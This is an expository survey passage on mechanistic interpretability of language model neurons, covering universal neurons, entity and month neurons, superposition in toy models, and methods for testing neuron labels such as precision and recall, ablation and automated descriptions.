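If a neuron's role reflects something useful about language, a second model trained on the same text might develop a neuron with the same role. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through all five copies. For each neuron in one copy, they then looked for the neuron in each other copy whose activations were most correlated with its own.

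With tens of thousands of candidates, some will match fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the activations in each layer, which keeps most of the information but destroys the individual neurons. They used the result as a baseline, subtracted it from the original result, and averaged over the four other copies. A neuron with an average best correlation of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 would score 0.6. They called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5, a cutoff they admit is arbitrary.

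In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, counted as universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, but 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. The researchers don't know why GPT-2 Small's share is so much higher. One possibility is that universal neurons become rarer as models grow.

Most of the universal neurons they inspected had a clear label, and the labels fell into families.

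| Family | What the neuron does | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Fires on one word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Position | Fires according to the token's position | First three layers |
| Previous token | Fires if the token before was, say, a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Syntax | Fires on negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout |
| Prediction | Promotes a set of tokens, such as years | Second half |
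| Suppression | Suppresses a set of tokens | Last few layers |

Some unigram neurons respond to letters. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron fires most strongly on the letter itself and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. Another large group of neurons responds to topics and settings, such as medical text or places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Elhage and colleagues had also found neurons that respond to geographic regions in SoLU models, and noted that they resemble neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

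A suppression neuron that lowers the logits of years fires far more often when the next token is actually a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it fires when a year is plausible but not certain, and that it keeps the prediction from becoming too confident. Many neurons promote or suppress the same set of tokens, which may let the model average out their errors.

A few universal neurons have roles that no list of words would reveal. Some adjust the model's overall confidence, as a later section describes, and others switch attention heads off. An attention head's weights have to sum to one, so a head that has nothing useful to contribute can put its weight on the first token of the text, which adds almost nothing to the head's output. Neuron 3594 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium pushes a head in the next layer to do this. When the researchers removed the neuron's contribution, the head attended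 less to the first token and its output grew.

The five models could have learned the same features even though few of their neurons are universal. If one model represented a feature in a single neuron and another spread it across many, this test would find no match. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of a model's behaviour, but that looking for neurons that recur across models is a good way to find ones with a clear meaning.

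### Newer and larger models

A public neuron viewer covers Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and 458,752 neurons. For each neuron, it shows the 32 passages, out of 4 million from educational web pages, that activated it most strongly. Many neurons in the lower layers respond to a single word or word fragment. A neuron in layer 15 responds to the idea of removing something to relieve a bad situation, and one in layer 24 responds to descriptions of highly intelligent and successful people. The viewer is useful for finding neurons to study, but it doesn't show the passages that activate them more weakly.

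Another approach is to start from a task and find the neurons that matter for it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does this for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should continue with "have" rather than "has". The circuit, meaning the small set of model parts that accounts for this choice, includes a neuron in layer 17 that fires on plural nouns in many languages. A neuron in layer 29 fires before forms of the verb "be", whatever the language. A gated neuron in layer 30 activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns, so its positive and negative activations need separate descriptions. These neurons matter for the task, but their labels still come from machine-written descriptions and top-activating examples.

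Some neurons may matter most when their values before the activation function are negative, which a list of their highest-activating texts would not show. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) describes a small set of neurons that assign clearly different negative values to similar inputs. They mainly separate grammatical words such as determiners and prepositions, with the strongest effects in early layers. Suppressing these negative values made the model much worse at predicting text and reduced its accuracy on grammar tests. The researchers had to disrupt far more of the other neurons to harm its predictions as much, and even then its grammar accuracy fell much less.

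### Famous people

In the first layer of GPT-2, neuron 1844 seems to respond to first names in general. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) shows that its weights resemble a simple sum of the vectors for names such as "Chris", "Kevin" and "Rebecca", with a cosine similarity of 0.69. A public database of neurons also labels it a first-name neuron.

The best-documented neuron for a single person is neuron 10941 in layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B, which responds to Barack Obama. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found it while searching for neurons tied to 200 well-known people, cities, countries and other subjects. For each one, they wrote prompts that mention it in different ways, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every neuron's activation at the end of the name and compared it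 with the neuron's usual level on 399 unrelated prompts. If $z$ is the activation's distance from that level in standard deviations, the neuron's score is

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}.$$

A neuron with a mean of 20 across the prompts scores 200 if its standard deviation is 2, but only 40 if its standard deviation is 10. The score is higher for neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. For 99% of the 200 subjects, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

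Yona and colleagues then checked the Obama neuron in several ways:

1. **Other spellings.** Most variants and misspellings of the name led to the same neuron. Similar searches with acronyms for the FBI and with the name of Paris in several languages gave similar results.
2. **Reversing it.** They multiplied the neuron's activation by −3. The model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, on a scale anchored by its answers about unfamiliar names. Recall of facts about Trump hardly changed, at 0.996.
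3. **Switching it on.** They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector there to an average over many subjects, and activated the neuron. The question might be "Who is the spouse of X?"

They also ran the last two tests on a larger scale. Reversing the neuron selectively damaged recall for 131 of the 200 subjects. The model had correctly answered 109 questions about these subjects when it saw the name. On those questions, activating the subject's own neuron put a correct answer among the model's top five next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they used the average vector alone or another subject's neuron.

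This is much stronger evidence than a list of examples, but it has gaps. Multiplying by −3 makes a neuron write the opposite of its usual output at three times the strength, rather than just silencing it. The test therefore shows that the neuron can disrupt recall, but not that recall needs it. The researchers also tuned the strength of the injection for each subject, which may make the results look better. A neuron with a high score could also fire on something unrelated to Obama. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models they tried.

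### LaTeX commands

In the larger SoLU models, Elhage and colleagues found an early neuron that responds to a backslash followed by "left". A tokenizer may split the LaTeX command \left into these two tokens. LaTeX is a system for typesetting mathematics, and \left makes an opening bracket fit the height of a formula. The "left/right" neuron described earlier is a different one that responds to the ordinary words.

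The evidence for the label is weak because it comes from browsing text that strongly activates the neuron, without controlled tests like those Yona and colleagues ran on the Obama neuron. A useful test would compare the neuron's response to "left" in formulas, in ordinary sentences and after a backslash in a file path, and then try \right and other LaTeX commands. This would show whether the neuron responds to \left specifically, to LaTeX commands in general or to any "left" after a backslash.

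Models distinguish pieces of LaTeX, but not necessarily with single neurons. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) groups tokens in context by how a model's behaviour on them reacts to small changes in its weights. It finds separate groups for the dollar sign that opens a formula, the dollar sign that closes it, commands such as \frac, and the brace that follows them. This doesn't show which neurons, if any, distinguish the groups.

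### Months

Researchers found month neurons in recurrent translation models before they studied transformers in this way. The neurons in those models are not feed-forward neurons in the sense used here. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) lists the top ten words for neuron 1925 in an English-French model. Nine are months, and the tenth is "presidential". *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) shows another month neuron that responds to "May" and "April". According to *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), small fixed sets such as months occupied fewer neurons in these translation models than open-ended categories such as nouns.

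For a transformer, the clearest candidate is neuron 400 in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium. Dar and colleagues found that both its input and output weights favour the names of months, but they did not run text through the model to see when the neuron fires. "May" and "March" would make good test cases, because both are also ordinary words.

A neuron that fired equally on all twelve month names would show that a word is a month but not which one. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the months in calendar order around a circle, and do the same with the days of the week. They took sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, grouped units with similar output directions, and looked at the part of the stream that each group represents. By intervening on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama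 3 8B, they also found that the models use them for calendar arithmetic, such as counting forward a given number of months.

A circle takes at least two numbers to describe. Put January at 0 degrees and each later month 30 degrees further on. A neuron whose input weights point towards January gets a dot product proportional to the cosine of the angle:

| Month | Dot product |
|---|---|
| January | 1 |
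| February, December | 0.87 |
| March, November | 0.5 |
| April, October | 0 |
| May to September | negative |

This neuron gives the same value for February and December, and a ReLU would also turn all the negative values into zero. A second neuron that points towards April would separate those two months. The plane of the circle need not line up with any coordinate of the residual stream, so moving from one month to the next can slightly change hundreds of the stream's coordinates.

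A group of units can respond to a wider range of calendar terms than a single unit can. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a learned group in GPT-2 that responds to days, months, seasons and years. The months also form a circle in this group, but only after the researchers fitted a projection to place them on one, so this is weaker evidence than the circles Engels and colleagues found.

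The circle may not be continuous, either. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the representation of a weekday gradually around its circle in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's predictions changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if the circle had seven separate positions. Engels and colleagues had reported that mentioning an early or late hour shifts a day's representation towards that of a neighbouring day. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Gupta and colleagues did not test months.

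## Why do many neurons respond to several unrelated things?

The leading explanation is superposition, in which features share neurons because the model has more features to represent than neurons. This happens in small artificial networks when their features are rarely active, and the early layers of real language models show signs of it. Neurons can respond to several unrelated things for other reasons too, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

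### The argument

The superposition hypothesis combines a claim about language with a fact about geometry. The claim is that text has far more useful features than a layer has neurons, and that each feature is rarely present. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens. If only one pair in 5,000 were worth recognizing as a unit, as "social security" is, there would be about 500,000 such features, more than all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2. Almost all of them are absent at any given point in a text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that language models can produce information about several of the people who wrote it, though their names presumably make up far fewer than one in a million tokens.

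A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $m$. The largest GPT-2's residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.025. A million random directions there would almost certainly all be within 12 degrees of perpendicular to one another.

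A layer could therefore represent each feature with its own direction, which is a pattern over many neurons, instead of its own neuron. The features then interfere with each other, because reading one also picks up a little of every other active feature. If all features have strength 1 and typical overlaps of 0.025, one other active feature causes an error of about 0.025. A hundred of them cause an error of about 0.25 if their signs are random. Superposition is therefore only useful if few features are active at once. It also makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, since a layer with more features than neurons can't have a separate neuron for each feature.

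### A network with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model. The toy-model study avoided this problem by using artificial data. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ features, and each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into a smaller number of values, $h = Wx$, and then tries to recover it:

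$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The $i$-th column of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Multiplying $h$ by $W^\top$ takes the dot product of $h$ with each of these directions, and $b$ adds a learned constant to each result. Training minimizes the squared error, with more weight on more important features.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depends on how rare the features are.

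| How often each feature is zero | What the model stores |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | The four most important, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | All five, as a pentagon |

Without the ReLU, the model never stores more features than it has dimensions, however rare the features are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, shows why with two features in one dimension. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and the model stores only the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ the second, except when both are present, because they cancel and both outputs are zero. The expected squared error is $2p^2$, compared with $p$ for a model that stores one feature and always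 outputs zero for the other. Storing the difference therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p = 0.01$ the error is 50 times smaller. A linear readout of $h$ never explains more than half of either feature's variance.

Whether features share dimensions depends on their importance as well as their rarity. In the related model of *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), the most important features get their own dimensions, the least important get none, and those in between may share. Features in this model share only if their values have a higher kurtosis than a bell curve. A feature that is usually 0 and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1 meets this condition if it is active less than a third of the time.

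In the toy models, features that occur together also tend to lie at right angles, while features that exclude each other tend to point in opposite directions. If real models do something similar, this would help explain why a neuron's meanings are often unrelated. LaTeX commands and river names rarely appear together, so letting them share a neuron causes little interference.

### Five features in two dimensions

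The pentagon is simple enough to work out by hand. Take five vectors of length 1, each 72 degrees from the next. The dot product of neighbours is $\cos 72° = 0.31$, and that of vectors two steps apart is $\cos 144° = -0.81$. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the five readings before the ReLU are

$$(1,\; 0.31,\; -0.81,\; -0.81,\; 0.31).$$

The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero but leaves a reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 removes those readings too, but it also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69. The model can make up for this with longer vectors. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, the true reading is 1 again and the neighbours' readings are still 0.

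| Active features | No bias | Bias −0.31 | Longer vectors, bias −0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at full strength | (1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31) | (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1, at half strength | (0.5, 0.15, 0, 0, 0.15) | (0.19, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.28, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 3, at full strength | (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0) | (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0) |

The last column gives the correct output for a feature that is either fully on or off, as long as it is the only one active, but it gives the wrong output for intermediate values, such as 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained toy models, whose features take any value from 0 to 1, have a slight negative bias and slightly longer vectors as a compromise.

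The bottom row shows what happens when features are not rare enough. Features 1 and 3 are active, but after the bias is added, the model outputs only feature 2, which is absent. If each feature is active 5% of the time, about 10% of inputs with at least one active feature have two or more. If each is active 1% of the time, the share falls to 2%.

The 0.31 between neighbours is an example of what Olah, Turner and Conerly call interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025). These are connections between features that exist because the features share space, not because they are usefully related. Olah and colleagues consider them a central obstacle to explaining a model as a whole instead of one example at a time.

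### Storing features is easier than computing them

The model described so far only stores features and reads them back. Its hidden values have no privileged basis, so it resembles the residual stream more than a feed-forward layer. The task is harder in a feed-forward layer, because each neuron applies its activation function to whatever mixture of features it receives, and the result has to be useful.

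The toy-model study tested this by training a network to compute the absolute value of each feature. If neurons aren't shared between features, this takes two neurons per feature, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The network had 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at that rate, but it was trained on 100. When features were active at least 30% of the time, every neuron responded to a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons responded to more than one, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic.

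In between, many neurons had one feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. Such a neuron looks monosemantic at its strongest activations and polysemantic at weaker ones, as in the LaTeX example from the discussion of SoLU.

In one solution the network learned, a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and writes to their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2, respectively.

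- If B is −1, the activation is 0.5. B's output correctly gets 1, and A's output gets an unwanted 0.25.
- If A is 1, the activation is 2. A's output correctly gets 1, but B's output gets an unwanted 4.

A second neuron then fires on A and pushes B's output far below zero. The final ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so the large, predictable error does no harm.

Theory suggests that shared neurons have a much lower limit for computation than for storage. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks that detect pairs of features. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width $m$, while the number of pairs it can detect grows no faster than about $m^2$. Doubling the width therefore roughly squares the number of features it can store, but at most roughly quadruples the number of pairs it can detect. The detection limit assumes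 a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision, and a network that must be able to detect any chosen set of pairs. A network built for one particular set may need fewer neurons.

Hänni and colleagues (2024) also describe a way to detect pairs of features with shared neurons. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of them are present. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both features in a pair shows whether that pair is present. Each neuron helps detect many pairs, but the neurons connected to both features in one pair share few other connections.

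Training may not find such a design even though one exists, and recent experiments disagree about when it does. According to Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing with shared neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to the set-up, which had accidentally mixed the features slightly in the target. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

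Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the unmixed task. With squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more, it handled all 100, with each feature using 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 features. The loss function can therefore determine whether a neuron serves several features. Language models are trained with neither loss, so it's unclear from these experiments which case applies to them.

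### Evidence in real language models

The most direct evidence comes from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They looked for over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each feature, they trained a linear classifier to detect it from the activations of at most $k$ neurons in a layer. If the classifier works with $k = 1$, a single neuron tracks the feature. If it needs several, the feature may be spread over them, or it may be a union of narrower features. For example, an "athlete" feature could be represented by separate neurons for separate sports.

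To find out what neurons in early layers do, they chose 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. They looked for neurons that fire on, for example, "prime factors" but not on "prime" or "factors" in other pairs, and found many that did so almost perfectly.

But on a wider range of text, these neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone labeling the neuron from its top-activating examples would have chosen a completely different label.

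Combining neurons removes much of the ambiguity. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on many other things, sometimes more strongly, but rarely on the same things as the other two. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. Suppose each neuron outputs 1 when it fires. "Social security" then gives a sum of 3, a phrase that activates only one of the neurons gives 1, and a threshold of 2 separates them. This is close to the design of Hänni and colleagues.

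Word pairs suit this kind of sharing because only one pair can end at any given token. Their features are therefore never active together and can't produce the error in the bottom row of the pentagon table. A word pair is also either present or absent, so the model doesn't have to recover intermediate values.

The weights provide a second clue. The pentagon required longer vectors and a negative bias. Similarly, the first quarter of the layers in the Pythia models stands out for neurons with large input weights and large negative biases. Superposition predicts this pattern, but the prediction comes from an idealized model, and other explanations are possible.

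In middle layers, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seem to respond to one broad context, such as French text, patent documents or code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron fires on the word "return" in Go but not in other languages that use the same keyword. They tested such neurons by fixing their activations at zero. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, zeroing the French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% and barely changed it on other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, zeroing a French neuron raised the error on French text by only 0.2%.

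Broad contexts may get their own neurons because they affect so many predictions and can occur together with almost any other feature. But there is limited evidence that each of these neurons responds to only one thing. The French neuron also fires on French names in text in other languages, which reasonably fits its label, and many code neurons don't fire on comments within code. A neuron could also respond to something so rare that no ordinary sample of text includes it. Gurnee and colleagues stress that this is hard to rule out.

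Their case for superposition in the early layers depends on there being more features than neurons. They argue that this is true but did not count the features. They note that GPT-3 has probably learned about more people than it has neurons (roughly five million). That seems plausible, but learning about a person might not require a feature specific to that person in any one layer.

### Other ways to get a neuron with several meanings

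Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. A layer with two neurons and two features could represent one feature as $(1, 1)$ and the other as $(1, -1)$. Both neurons would then help represent both features, even though the directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemanticity to this freedom to choose coordinates, and says that activation functions only partly counteract it. One of its examples is a unit in an image classifier that responds to both lipstick and wild boars.

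Gurnee and colleagues tested a version of this explanation. They mixed the activations in each layer with a random matrix and compared the 50 best single neurons for each compound term with the 50 best mixed directions. The neurons recognized the terms better, so the features line up with neurons to some extent, more than they would under an arbitrary rotation. The test doesn't exclude a partial rotation, and the classifiers only had to distinguish a term from other word pairs that shared a word with it.

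Two unrelated features can end up on the same neuron by chance, because training starts from random weights and a feature may settle on whichever neuron happens to match it best at the start. As *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) explains, Lecomte and colleagues showed mathematically that this can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are more neurons than features. Shi and colleagues add that noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activations, can keep the features together afterwards.

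If 1,000 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about 42% of the neurons with at least one feature would have two or more. With 10,000 neurons, the share would be about 5%. Training may later separate some of these features, so this calculation only shows how common accidental sharing could be at the start.

**Unrecognized concepts.** A neuron may respond to a single concept that people have no word for or have not thought of. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists this "concept mismatch" as a possible cause alongside superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found a simple case, a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers very well, although titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, so "title or heading" describes the neuron better than two separate meanings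 would.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied a more common version, in which a neuron fires on "bank" whether it means a lender or a riverside. Such a neuron may simply detect the word. In nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, they compared activations on 407 words with several meanings. Sentences that shared a word but not its meaning activated more similar sets of neurons than sentences that shared a meaning but not the word. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 when only the word was shared and 0.076 when only the meaning was.

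Shared words accounted for much of the apparent polysemanticity in this test. Among neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated the same neuron shared a word. Ait Hou and Hwa caution that the figure applies only to words with several meanings, not to text in general. When they corrected the score for word detectors in GPT-2, they reclassified about 10% of the flagged neurons. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 clearest detectors for each word. Shared words also can't explain a neuron that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

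Loose measurements can also make neurons look more polysemantic than they are. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a GPT-2 neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active neurons for more than one class of text. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. But two random sets of this size would overlap by 30%, and the two kinds of review differ little except in their verdict.

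Some features need several dimensions. The months of the year, for example, form a circle in some models, as described earlier. Someone who counted each month as a separate feature would find twelve features in two dimensions and might call it superposition, while someone who counted the circle as one two-dimensional feature would not. A January neuron's weaker responses to nearby months could look arbitrary to someone unaware of the circle.

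This changes what counts as a feature, but it doesn't make superposition unnecessary, because a model could have more circles than it can fit at right angles to each other. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that methods for finding a few active directions can still find local structure in such features. Circles may even result from compression. Shi and colleagues report that Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on correlated features, which the networks arranged in clusters and cycles like those in language models. Overlap between correlated features helped these networks recover them, whereas the pentagon's overlap only causes errors.

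### Telling the explanations apart

If a shortage of neurons causes the sharing, it should disappear in a model with neurons to spare, whereas accidental sharing should become rarer but persist. The large OPT models don't fit the shortage explanation easily, since Voita and colleagues found that many of their early neurons never fired on a large sample of text. Gurnee and colleagues also found the clearest signs of superposition in early layers, although in smaller models from another family. A simple shortage wouldn't explain why a model leaves some neurons unused while others respond to several unrelated things. However, the model may use its neurons inefficiently, or some of the silent neurons may respond to rare patterns.

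Another difference is whether sharing helps the model. Superposition should improve predictions, so preventing it should make them worse, as seemed to happen in the first SoLU models. Accidental sharing brings no such benefit, so removing it should do no harm and might even help. Kong and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues also describe, split neurons into several with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of connections the same. On logic tasks, the neurons became less polysemantic and accuracy rose, most of all where many features had shared each neuron. This shows that interference reduces accuracy, but not whether the sharing was accidental, since splitting neurons would help either way.

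Lists of examples can't settle the question. A 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, found coherent patterns in the top-activating examples of random directions about as often as in those of neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) adopted superposition as a working hypothesis, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed it among the field's core hypotheses in November 2026. To establish superposition in a particular layer, researchers would have to identify more features there than the layer has neurons. They have tried to do this with sparse autoencoders, but there is disagreement about whether the units found this way are the model's own features.

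## How can a claim about what a neuron means be tested?

To test the claim that a neuron represents months, a researcher has to look beyond the texts that make it fire most strongly. The neuron may also fire on other things, fail to fire on some months, or have no effect on what the model writes about months. Language models can now describe every neuron in a model and score the descriptions, but a high score is weak evidence, because researchers have found similar scores for units extracted from networks with random weights.

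### An imaginary "months" neuron

Suppose a neuron's 20 top-activating examples all contain the name of a month, and the neuron fires on that name. This is a good reason to suspect that the neuron encodes months, but it leaves the neuron's weaker activations unexamined. The SoLU researchers lost confidence in their own measure because it also left weaker activations unexamined.

A better sample covers the whole activation range. The researcher could divide the range into ten bands and read the same number of examples from each. The weaker bands might contain version numbers and the names of Roman emperors. But the neuron fires on every text in this sample, so the researcher can't use it to find months that the neuron ignores.

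To find cases where it is wrong to describe a neuron as detecting months, the researcher has to start from the concept. The test sentences should include all twelve months, their abbreviations and their names in other languages, along with pairs such as "in May" and "you may", and near misses such as "Tuesday" and "spring". If the neuron fires on "May" in both senses, it may be detecting words rather than months. If it fires only on "December", the description was far too broad.

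If a neuron is labelled as responding to month names and its output weights favour those names, that supports the label, and the result doesn't depend on which texts were chosen. A mismatch doesn't refute the label, because a neuron could fire on "April" and promote years, as in "April 2015". Like other checks that use token lists, this one is most useful for neurons in late layers.

Ablation and steering test whether the model uses the neuron. In ablation, the researcher could fix the activation at its average and see whether the model becomes less likely to continue "The month after April is" with "May", while its predictions on unrelated text stay the same. In steering, the researcher would raise the activation and check whether month names become more likely. The researcher would need to compare both results with the effects of same-sized changes to other neurons.

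An ablation that has no effect is ambiguous, because other neurons may have the same function. Successful steering can also mislead, because an extreme activation may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. The evidence for the label would be strongest if intervening on the neuron had a selective effect on months and the label also did well on the text-based tests.

### Precision and recall

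Counting both kinds of error makes the text-based tests more exact. This table uses invented numbers to describe the months neuron's behaviour on a million tokens.

| | Neuron fires | Neuron is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Month name | 800 | 200 |
| Any other token | 1,200 | 997,800 |

Precision is the share of month names on which the neuron fires, and recall is the share of the neuron's activations that are on month names:

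$$\text{precision} = \frac{800}{800+200} = 0.8, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{800}{800+1{,}200} = 0.4.$$

These definitions treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron will fire. Someone who instead treated the neuron as a detector of months would swap the two names. The F1 score, which combines them, is the same either way:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 + 0.4} \approx 0.53.$$

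Accuracy would be a poor test here because the neuron rarely fires. The description "fires on months" is correct for 99.86% of tokens, but "never fires" is correct for 99.8%.

The result also depends on what counts as firing. Suppose 310 of the 2,000 activations are strong, and 300 of those are on months. If only strong activations count, recall rises from 0.4 to 0.97, while precision falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Someone who read only the strongest examples would see that nearly all of them are on months, but would miss the weaker activations on other tokens and the months on which the neuron doesn't fire strongly.

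A description can fail by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group that develops tools for scoring descriptions, gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Describing it as firing on "stop" gives high recall but low precision, while describing it as firing on "stop" after "don't" gives high precision but low recall.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

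A neuron's apparent meaning can change completely depending on which texts are used to study it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied this in BERT, a model that represents text but does not generate it. They gave the model 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

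Among the Quora questions, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the most activating sentences began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". In the novels, they described people taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset alone suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences from a single dataset. Some sets contained the top-activating sentences for a neuron. Others contained the top-activating sentences for a random direction (a random weighted combination of neurons) or sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

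| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top-activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

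Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar topics have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest in any direction are often close together and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the topic of the furthest sentences differs from one dataset to another. A few unusual sentences add to the effect. In the Quora data, the most distant 1% of sentences accounted for 48% of all top activations, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

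Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers sorted each dataset's sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within each dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than expected by chance.

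The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of BERT's final vector for a sentence, not hidden units of a feed-forward layer. BERT's architecture does not make these coordinates a privileged basis, so there was less reason to expect them to do better than random directions. The finding that the two did equally well may therefore not hold for feed-forward neurons. The warning about datasets does seem to apply to them, because the Pythia neuron described earlier fires on both "prime factors" and fragments of German words. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

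### Automated descriptions and their scores

Careful tests take too long to do by hand for hundreds of thousands of neurons. In its 2023 project, OpenAI had GPT-4 do both the describing and the scoring for the largest GPT-2:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 read text excerpts with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description.
2. **Simulate.** Given only the description and some new text, GPT-4 predicted the activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
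3. **Score.** The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations.

If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the predicted one, and bars denote averages, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect prediction and about 0 for an uninformative one.

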